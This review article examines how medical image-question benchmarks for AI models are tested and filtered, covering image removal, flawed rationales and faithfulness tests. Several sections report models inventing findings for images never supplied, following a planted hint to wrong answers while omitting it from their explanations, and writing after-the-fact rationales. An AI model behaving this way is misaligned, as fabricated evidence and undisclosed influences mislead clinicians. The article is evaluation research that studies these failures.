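LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to everything. Mistral Small 4 changed 13.6% of its answers when the correct answer stayed the same and 15.0% when it reversed, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the disease. The other three models used the X-rays, but badly. Gemma 4, for example, changed about 22% of its answers when the correct answer stayed the same and only about 54% when it reversed.

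The first column shows that these three models changed about a quarter of their correct answers when given a new patient's X-ray, even though the right answer stayed the same. Some of GPT-5's 31.7-point fall on the NEJM test may likewise come from the change of picture alone. The share could be quite different, because the X-ray models are smaller and answered yes/no questions.

### Doctors under the same conditions

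Neither Gu and colleagues nor Asadi and colleagues asked doctors to answer the questions without the images. The clinicians who selected the 175 NEJM questions didn't take the test, and doctors could also use the answer options as hints. If doctors averaged 30% without the images, less than half of GPT-5's 17.7-point lead over chance would remain to be explained.

The available human results come from people who could see the images. Two of the three radiologists in the chest X-ray study read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The X-rays were therefore probably clear enough to read, at least for most of the questions.

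*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares image questions with text questions from Polish medical exams. Human candidates found the two kinds about equally hard, but most of the models did worse on the image questions, which suggests that they are weaker at using pictures. When the researchers hid either the image or the text of each image question, the models generally scored higher without the image.

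## Correct answers with flawed rationales

In the experiments so far, researchers changed a question and used the model's answers to infer what it relied on. They can also ask the model to explain its answer and have doctors check this rationale for mistakes. In the best-known study of this kind, doctors found flaws in more than a third of the rationales given for correct answers. But doctors can only grade the written rationale, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

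### Three questions about a rationale

Suppose a model picks chlamydia for the man with pain on urination. Its explanation is that the white cells, negative culture and recent unprotected sex all fit that infection.

A doctor can compare the rationale with a textbook and confirm that it is medically correct. The doctor can also compare it with the question stem, which contains every fact the rationale cites. If the model had added that the man had a discharge, the rationale would fail this second check because the stem doesn't mention one, even though chlamydia often causes it.

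The model may not have used these considerations to reach its answer. It could have written the same explanation after remembering the question from a website, or after ruling out lupus and tuberculosis and picking the more common of the remaining diseases. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, so in either case the explanation would be unfaithful, even if it were medically excellent. A faithful rationale can be medically worthless, such as "I chose A because it was the longest option."

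Even careful expert grading therefore can't establish faithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, makes the same point and concludes that researchers have to intervene, for example by removing a cited fact and seeing whether the answer changes.

### How physicians graded GPT-4V

Jin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, on 207 questions from the NEJM Image Challenge (*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, 2024). They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer.

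Nine physicians first answered the questions in their own specialties. They then graded each part of GPT-4V's rationales as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with NEJM's official answer and explanation available. Each question had one grader.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly and the physicians 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the physicians could look things up, they scored 95.2%. The table shows how often the graders found flaws in the rationales for GPT-4V's 169 correct answers, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

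| Part of the rationale | Flawed, among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% (46) |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% (15) |
| Reasoning | 12.4% (21) |
| At least one part | 35.5% (60) |

Some rationales had flaws in more than one part, so the first three counts add up to more than 60. GPT-4V answered 109 of the 207 questions (53%) correctly with no flaw in its rationale.

### A correct diagnosis with a gap in the reasoning

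One question involved light-near dissociation, in which the pupils barely react to light but still narrow when the eyes focus on something close. GPT-4V chose the correct diagnosis, but it gave no sound reason for rejecting Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition with a very different origin that also causes light-near dissociation.

A rationale can describe light-near dissociation accurately and still not justify the answer, because the sign occurs in both conditions. Argyll Robertson pupils, a classic sign of late syphilis, are usually small and present in both eyes, and a complete rationale would have used a difference like this to separate the two conditions. A test-taker who had narrowed the choice to two diagnoses and then guessed could have written much the same rationale as GPT-4V.

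Other flaws seem less serious. On another question, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease, and cited several pieces of evidence. But it failed to recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles had the same cause. The 35.5% figure doesn't distinguish flaws that undermine the diagnosis from those that barely affect it.

Correct answers that followed flawed image descriptions also have two possible explanations. GPT-4V described the image before answering, so either the mistake in the description didn't matter or the model got the answer from something else, such as the text or the options. The second explanation is plausible because later models answered about two thirds of NEJM questions correctly without the image. Retesting GPT-4V without images on the 46 questions with flawed descriptions would have helped show which explanation was right.

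### How far to trust the grades

Physicians didn't always agree on what counted as a flaw. When a second grader reviewed the 34 questions in general internal medicine, agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.698 for reasoning, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.470 for image descriptions. Graders agreed least on image descriptions, which also had the most flaws, so different physicians might have reported a noticeably different share of flawed descriptions.

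Graders may also have missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.917 between physicians' own accuracy and the share of hidden flaws they reported. The stronger physicians may have been better at spotting mistakes, in which case the true share would be above 35.5%. But each physician graded different questions, and nine specialties is a small sample, so differences between the specialties could also produce this pattern.

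The study didn't grade the physicians' own rationales, although Jin and colleagues planned to do so later. Doctors can also misdescribe a picture and still choose the right diagnosis. Without the physicians' error rate under the same rubric, readers can't tell whether 35.5% is unusually high.

In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, health professionals compared GPT-4V's explanations with expert-written ones for 150 questions from AMBOSS, a study platform for medical exams. Of the 95 questions that GPT-4V answered correctly, they preferred the expert's explanation on 19 and GPT-4V's on 15, and had no preference on 61. Of the questions it answered incorrectly, they preferred the expert's explanation on 47 and GPT-4V's on none.

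GPT-4V's explanations for correct answers seemed about as good as the experts'. But asking readers which text they prefer is a less strict test than checking each part for errors. Fifteen of GPT-4V's 95 explanations for correct answers didn't interpret the image at all, and this doesn't seem to have bothered readers much.

### Evidence from newer models

In their tests on image questions, Gu and colleagues read explanations from several newer models, including GPT-5. Some explanations supported a correct answer with image features that didn't exist. Others reinforced an early misreading in later reasoning, or laid out orderly steps that did little to lead the model to its answer. Gu and colleagues give examples of these patterns but don't report how common each one was. In one set of examples, they asked GPT-5 for its reasoning only after it had answered, so its explanations may be justifications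 of the answers rather than records of how it reached them.

They also tested whether asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on about 100 samples from NEJM and VQA-RAD. This request lowered the scores of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The same request had greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to radiotherapy calculations with "None of the other answers" as an option. Step-by-step reasoning may help less when the hard part is seeing the image correctly. Some of the tested models, such as o3, reason before answering by default, so the instruction may have added little. With so few questions, a change of a few points could also be due to chance.

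Image reading was still a weakness in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, which tested whether models could detect heart attacks in electrocardiogram images. Two clinicians judged 12 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 explanations fully correct and 20 completely incorrect. Of GPT-4o's 40 explanations, they judged 2 fully correct and 23 completely incorrect. These figures include explanations for wrong diagnoses, so they can't be compared directly with the 35.5% for GPT-4V.

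In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) studied DeepSeek R1's reasoning on 100 text questions from MedQA. R1 answered 93 correctly, and they focused on the seven it missed. They report that its clinical judgement was generally sound elsewhere, but don't say how many of the 93 correct answers had flawed reasoning.

A score can also understate the quality of a model's reasoning. Some of the seven wrong answers followed mostly good reasoning. In one case, R1 recognised that a clot, probably from the heart, had blocked blood flow to a patient's leg and that treatment was urgent. It chose surgery to remove the clot, but the correct next step was to start the blood thinner heparin.

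The rate of flawed rationales may have fallen a good deal since 2024, but none of these studies repeats the GPT-4V grading on a current reasoning model.

### Explanations of images that nobody supplied

A rationale can also describe evidence that doesn't exist. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that hadn't been provided, GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report with the usual headings and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 2.5 Pro described small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits in a retina, which are signs of diabetic eye disease. Gemini 3 Pro located a stroke on the left side of a brain scan. GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked which tissue a microscope slide showed.

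The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing image 200 times in each of five categories, including skin moles and electrocardiograms. Diseases were more common overall than normal findings and refusals. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

These rationales don't match the evidence, but only someone who knows the image is missing can see this. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones models wrote when they had an image. Their methods don't include a blinded test with clinicians, which would be stronger evidence. Still, GPT-5's report of normal findings could accompany many real chest X-rays.

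When a question includes an image, a rationale that physicians grade as correct may also not show that the model used the image. Suppose a model guesses dermatomyositis from the options and then describes the rash typical of the disease. If the guess is right, the description will probably match the photograph, and a physician will mark it as correct even though the model hadn't used the image.

### Checking each step

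Some researchers divide a rationale into steps and label each one to find where the reasoning goes wrong. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to medical questions, including some from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. It has a correct chain of reasoning and one with errors for each of 6,500 test questions, with 113,910 labelled steps in total. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians took part in the review.

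In one example, the faulty chain includes a made-up blood test result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that some tumours release. The result appears in step 5 and again in steps 8 and 9. The chain still ends with the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma, so it would get full marks on an exam that scored only the answer.

The set tests how well a model can find errors that the researchers inserted deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes on their own. The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. Each F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the steps of that kind and is usually right when it labels a step that way.

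| Model checking the steps | Wrong steps found | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 63.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on this task | 75.7% | 86.6% |

QwQ-32B found the most wrong steps because it marked most steps as wrong, accepting only 15.9% of the correct steps in the faulty chains. Qwen3 8B did best overall after training on 6,870 similar questions, but it often missed omissions. It detected 97.5% of the steps with wrong numbers, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those affected by a missing prerequisite.

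Most of the leading models also did slightly worse on 700 chains with mild errors that left the final answer unchanged. Across the nine models tested, scores were an average of 1.5 points lower. Errors may be somewhat harder to spot when the final answer is correct, although these errors were also milder.

Physicians find this work difficult too. Two physicians who independently labeled a sample of 5,763 steps gave the same label 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. When a model's label for a step differs from the official one, a doctor may therefore agree with the model's label.

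An AI judge can be more reliable when it can compare the reasoning with an expert's rationale. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* tested such a judge on answers from twelve models. Its average precision was 0.849, so experts disagreed with about 15% of the reasoning it accepted. In one error, the judge gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model had considered and later rejected.

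### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro explained their answers to 100 MedQA questions. The models could give up to five steps and had to support each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then hid one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

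The other 90% of the stated reasons may still have been genuine, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. In the chlamydia question, a good doctor would probably still choose chlamydia from the list if the unprotected sex were hidden, but could honestly cite the sexual history when it was there. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that hiding one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons.

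The paper also states that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading. The claim compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and the models had few wrong answers to begin with. For GPT-5, the published figures imply that removing a step corrected about a third of the eight wrong answers but made about 5% of the 92 right ones wrong, a small net loss of accuracy. The other two models also lost accuracy overall.

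Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six mostly smaller models on 150 MedQA questions. Deleting a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. They interpret these results as a sign that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

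Uncertainty is a simpler explanation. A model with high confidence in an easy answer will keep it when one clue is removed, but a model with little confidence in any option may change its answer after any edit, or with no edit at all. In the study, answers that varied more between identical runs also changed more often after a deletion, which fits this explanation. In the worked example, one of the "deleted" concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, which the model had inferred and which doesn't appear in the printed case. The answer still changed, possibly because of random variation.

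Collecting many answers to each question reduces this problem. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) collected 50 responses per question and compared how much each concept affected the answers with how often the explanations mentioned it. On one MedQA question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept, but its explanations never mentioned it. This is better evidence of an unfaithful rationale because it identifies an influence on the answers that the explanations left out.

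The test is clearer still when researchers introduce a known influence on the model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models usually chose it anyway.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Chose the hinted wrong option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 74% | Almost never |
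| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 85% | Almost never |

Following the hint is partly obedience, since a user who states the answer may seem to want agreement. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, which is harder to excuse because it clearly caused most of the wrong answers. A program searched for these mentions and may have missed subtle ones, but it agreed with human reviewers on the sample they checked.

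### When a wrong reason matters to a doctor

Imperfect explanations can still help doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 NEJM image cases without answer options. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, which had little or no explanation.

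Part of the second difference may come from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% in its standard output. Step-by-step explanations had no significant benefit in an analysis limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, but that analysis left out the cases in which the format was likely to matter most.

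Whether an explanation was correct had little effect on how often the radiologists followed the diagnosis. When GPT-4's standard output gave a wrong diagnosis, for example, they followed it 25.0% of the time if the explanation was correct and 30.6% if it was not. If this holds in practice, doctors will often accept a correct diagnosis without noticing that the explanation is flawed.

A flawed rationale may do no harm if the doctor uses only the diagnosis, but it becomes a problem when the doctor also acts on the explanation. In the teratoma example, a doctor who believed the invented AFP result might not order the test, although the real value could affect treatment and follow-up. In the pupil example, a doctor who accepted the reasoning might rule out syphilis without testing for it. If a model misread a scan but still gave the right diagnosis, the doctor could biopsy the wrong location.

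An unfaithful explanation can mislead a doctor even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a doctor tells a model that pneumonia seems likely and asks for its opinion. If the model agrees because of that remark but cites only the cough and fever, the doctor may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

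## Combining the tests into robustness scores and filtered question sets

Each test in the earlier sections gives its own result, which makes it hard to compare models overall. Gu and colleagues averaged the results of five of their tests into one robustness score. Asadi and colleagues instead deleted every question that a model could answer without seeing the image and compared models on the rest.

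### The robustness score

Gu and colleagues give each model a fragility value f for each test, from 0 (no weakness) to 1. Robustness on that test is r = 1 - f, and the overall score is the plain average:

R = (r1 + r2 + r3 + r4 + r5)/5

The table lists the formulas, with all accuracies in percent. A fall or rise that comes out negative counts as zero.

| Test | Fragility | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, all JAMA and NEJM questions | (1,141 × JAMA fall + 743 × NEJM fall)/(100 × 1,884) | 0.075 |
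| Image removed, 175 questions that need it | (accuracy - 20)/80 | 0.221 |
| Options reordered, no image | fall/100 | 0.057 |
| Distractors replaced | (0.5 × A + 0.3 × B + 0.2 × C)/100 | 0.173 |
| Image swapped | fall/100 | 0.317 |

In the fourth formula, A is the fall without the image when new options replace all four distractors. B is the rise with the image after the same replacement, and C is the rise without the image when "Unknown" replaces one distractor. Gu and colleagues don't explain the weights.

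Without the images, GPT-5 lost 3.68 points on the JAMA cases and 13.33 on the NEJM cases. The weighted average fall is (1,141 × 3.68 + 743 × 13.33)/(100 × 1,884) = 0.075, so its robustness on this test is 0.925.

Applying the formulas to the published accuracies of five models gives these robustness values:

| Model | Image removed, all | Image removed, needed | Reordered | Distractors | Swapped | Mean |
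|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| o3 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o scores well above the other four models on robustness, although it was the least accurate of the five on both journals' questions. One of its two perfect values comes from refusing to answer without the image, which is sensible. The other comes from the image swap, where its accuracy was low with the original images and rose slightly with the new ones. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly with the new images, but its robustness is only 0.68 because its accuracy with the original images was much higher.

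### Opposite rewards for the same answer

Two of the five tests remove the images but score models in opposite ways. A model's robustness score drops if its accuracy across all the JAMA and NEJM questions falls without the images, but also if its accuracy on the 175 questions that require an image stays above chance.

If the 175 questions are all among the 743 NEJM questions, each extra correct answer to one of them without the image adds about 0.0005 to the robustness value over all the questions but subtracts about 0.007 from the value on the 175. So refusing to answer raises the score until the model's accuracy falls to 20%. Below that, further refusals can only lower it.

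A test-taker with perfect knowledge would also lose points. Suppose this person answers every question correctly with the images. Without them, they fall to chance on the 175 questions but still answer all the others correctly from the text. They would lose 140 of the 1,884 questions, for a robustness of 0.926, almost the same as GPT-5's 0.925. If they did everything else perfectly, their overall score would be 0.985. A program that guessed at random would score nearly 1, because none of the changes would affect its accuracy.

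The score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported beside it. Dividing each fall in accuracy by how far the model originally scored above chance would help with the image swap, where weak models' accuracy can't fall far. It wouldn't resolve the conflict between the two image-removal tests. To do that, the researchers would have to leave out the questions that mix necessary and unnecessary images, or decide in advance how far a sound test-taker's accuracy should fall.

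### How B-Clean filters a question set

Asadi and colleagues call their filter B-Clean. They first run every model in the comparison on the full question set in mirage mode, which means without the images and without telling the models that the images are missing. They then remove each question that at least one model answered correctly, and give the models the remaining questions with the images. An optional step, which they skipped in their own trial, is to train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, then delete any remaining questions it can answer.

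The trial compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three question sets. The filter removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro (leaving 428 of 1,730 questions), 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM (leaving 514 of 2,000) and 77.0% of MicroVQA (leaving 240 of 1,042).

| Question set | Model | All questions | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
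| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% |

The second- and third-ranked models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that answers given without visual evidence had partly inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps are only 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514, or about five and ten questions, which is well within sampling error. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models were already practically tied in the original ranking.

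GPT-5.1's 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared, a change too large to attribute to chance. The lead had come from questions that at least one of the three models could answer without the image. Those questions may have allowed shortcuts, or they may have been the ones where subject knowledge helps most.

### Questions removed by luck

B-Clean would remove many questions even from a set with no shortcuts. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so B-Clean would remove about 49% of the questions by chance alone. With four options, as on MMMU-Pro, it would remove about 58%.

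The 74% to 77% of questions that the filter removed therefore includes some that models guessed correctly, as well as those they can answer from the text. If at least one model could answer a share x of the questions from the text, and all three guessed independently on the rest, then x + 0.488(1 - x) = 0.743 on MedXpertQA-MM, which gives x = 0.50. The same calculation gives 55% for MicroVQA and 41% for MMMU-Pro. These estimates are rough, since models often make the same guess or decline to answer, and both would reduce the number of questions removed by luck. Asadi and colleagues caution that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a poor question set, but they don't estimate how much of the rate is due to luck.

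If each model's correct answers without the image had been unrelated to the others', about 219 MicroVQA questions would have remained after filtering, close to the actual 240. On MMMU-Pro, about 251 would have remained, far fewer than the actual 428. All three models therefore seem to have been able to answer many of the same MMMU-Pro questions from the text. On MicroVQA, the models answered largely different questions correctly, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

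The problem grows with every model added to the comparison. If ten models guessed independently, about 11% of a five-option set would remain. Adding a model also changes the questions on which the others are compared, so results from two B-Clean comparisons can't be combined. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with those of a model that wasn't included in the filtering.

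### Odd and very hard questions stay in

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA set, or about 37 correct answers out of 240. Random guessing would average 48 correct answers and would yield 37 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so GPT-5.1 seems to have done worse than chance even though it could see the images.

The filter itself can produce this result. GPT-5.1 got every remaining question wrong without the image. If it still didn't use the image when given it, it would score 0% by repeating its earlier answers, or about 20% by making new random guesses. A model that usually repeats its wrong answers but sometimes picks a different option could score between the two.

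Several kinds of question are likely to remain after filtering. In some, the text suggests a wrong answer and only the image corrects it, so they are well suited to testing image reading. Others are too hard for any of the models, with or without the image. Questions with a wrong official key also tend to remain, because a model that reasons well won't choose the keyed answer. If 5% of MicroVQA's keys were wrong and no model happened to choose those answers, the 52 affected questions would make up 22% of the filtered set.

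B-Clean also discards many questions on which the image helped. Adding the images raised GPT-5.1's total on MicroVQA from 456 correct answers to about 641, a net gain of 185. Only 37 of those came from the filtered set. The other 148 (80%) came from questions the filter had removed because another model, perhaps by luck, had answered them correctly without the image. Someone who saw only the 15.4% score would conclude that GPT-5.1 can hardly use microscope images, which the full results contradict.

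The researchers could reduce these problems by filtering with one group of models and testing another, so that no model faced a set chosen from its own mistakes. They could also rerun the models without images on only the filtered questions. The first image-free score on that set is zero by construction, but a second run with fresh guesses would give a usable baseline for the 15.4%.

Requiring repeated success would help too. If a question were removed only when a model answered it correctly without the image in three different option orders, a model that guessed afresh each time would pass 0.8% of the time. Three such models would remove about 2% of the questions by luck, instead of 49%. This would only partly fix the problem, because a model that chooses the same diagnosis in every order will still be right by chance on some questions.

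### Comparing a filter with random removal

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, filter questions by how predictable their answers are. They divide a question set into five parts, train a small text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested it on every part. Each question's bias score is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which depends less on luck than marking the answer right or wrong.

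Two sets of non-medical questions contain patterns that a model can learn. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer of two objects in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

Training on the other questions raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench. It barely changed the score on MMMU (-0.7 points), the set from which MMMU-Pro was developed, even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions mostly from general knowledge and VSI-Bench questions from patterns in the set. B-Clean removes both kinds of question but doesn't identify which kind each one is.

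Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench using hand-written rules based on these patterns. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the widening depended on which questions were removed. The filter also changed the content of the set, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. For this reason, they released the filtered set alongside the original rather than as a replacement. Asadi and colleagues report neither a random-removal comparison nor a breakdown of the questions their filter removed.

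### Clinicians' ratings of the question sets

Experts can also judge what a question set tests before any model answers it. Gu and colleagues had clinicians rate widely used sets on ten features, using a three-point scale. Five features concern reasoning: the number of steps, the clinical background needed, changes over time, uncertainty, and the effect on medical decisions. The other five concern the image, including whether the question can be answered from the text alone and how closely one has to look at the image. Three board-certified clinicians rated each feature, and the researchers used the median rating.

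The clinicians rated NEJM's questions high on both reasoning and visual demands. They found that JAMA's questions need a good deal of reasoning, but judged most of them solvable from the text. VQA-RAD and two other sets depend on the image but need little reasoning. OmniMedVQA, a large collection of medical image questions, rated low on both. A high score on OmniMedVQA is therefore weaker evidence of diagnostic ability than the same score on NEJM.

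Agreement between the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (used for more than two raters), ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. The raters agreed most on whether the text alone was enough and least on how much visual detail a question needed. These values are imprecise because there were so few sets that a single changed rating can shift kappa noticeably. The paper gives the number of sets as six in one place and nine in another.

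A rating for a whole set also hides differences between its questions. NEJM's set has a high visual rating, yet models can answer many of its questions without the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* avoids this by rating each question. Of its 286 questions, 15 didn't need the image, 131 needed both image and text, and 140 depended mainly on the image. With labels like these, researchers can report a separate score for each group without deleting any questions.

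### Private and renewed questions

Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated question sets, because public questions end up in training data. *The Open Benchmark Paradox Must Be Resolved through Sovereign Medical Evaluation* (2026) proposes national testing systems, in which health authorities would keep the questions isolated from developers and update them as medical guidelines and laws changed.

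Private questions make memorisation less likely, but they don't stop a model from learning patterns. The small text-only model beat radiologists on private questions. Outsiders also can't check a hidden set for wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording.

Restricting access to exam questions doesn't rule out contamination either. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used questions that aren't freely available online. The researchers compared the exam dates with the models' training cutoffs and found no evidence that contamination had a substantial direct effect. They note that the models could still have been trained on licensed copies of the questions or on study materials that paraphrase them.

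A program that edits questions during the test, like the one Pan and colleagues built, can keep producing new versions without anyone having to keep a question set secret. But someone has to check that each new version still has the intended answer.

### Reporting image-free scores and baselines

Routinely testing models without the image takes less work than writing a new exam. Asadi and colleagues propose that every evaluation of image questions include this test and compare the scores with and without the image. The difference alone isn't enough, since a small one can be legitimate and a large one may come from refusals. Evaluations should report both accuracies together with the number of refusals.

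Simple baselines belong in the same table as the models' scores, which could otherwise suggest more diagnostic skill than the models have. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a text-only model on 2,548 chest X-ray questions. It scored 55.3%, while answering "No" every time would have scored 52.0%. They list this baseline beside the models' results and give separate results for the 1,976 questions that need the image.

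Asadi and colleagues found that naming the question set in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when it was tested without images. The prompts in their main tests named the set, so the scores without images, and the number of questions B-Clean removed, may be higher than a neutral prompt would give.

Withholding the image can't reveal every shortcut. Some medical images include a label or caption that gives away the diagnosis. A model needs the image to read that text, so the question appears to require image interpretation, and B-Clean would tend to keep it. *MedQA-MM* looked for such cases by having GPT-5.4 check whether any text in an image pointed to one of the options.

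### Option orders and human controls

Asking each question with its options in several orders is easy to automate, but it multiplies the computing cost and addresses only bias toward certain letters or positions. The answers of current leading models rarely depend on option order, so the money might be better spent on other checks.

Human controls help show whether a change made the task harder for everyone, which is the hardest question in this kind of research. They are expensive, and even the Polish study had human responses for only some of its questions. But a useful control can be small. If doctors gave 200 answers to NEJM questions without the images and got 30% right, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points, precise enough to tell whether GPT-5's 37.7% was unusual. The same doctors should also answer some unaltered questions, so that researchers can compare how far the doctors'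 and the model's scores fell as well as their final scores.

### What a better exam could support

Even a well-filtered exam with human controls may not show how well a model would perform with patients. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers should check medical question sets against the real tasks they are supposed to represent. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Most altered-question experiments compare one version of an exam with another, so they can uncover a flaw in the exam without showing that either version predicts clinical performance.

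In *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that question sets and such scores should be used only to choose which models to study further. They point out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest test scores have benefited patients. They would base decisions about deployment on other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow a system's use with new patients, and they want policy changes that reward developers for this kind of evidence.

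Under the proposal, altered questions would still help hospitals rule out models before a trial. For example, a hospital could drop a model from its shortlist that described X-rays nobody had uploaded. A model that passed the same test would still need a trial, because the exam can't show how doctors will use its answers or how it will handle the hospital's own records and patients.
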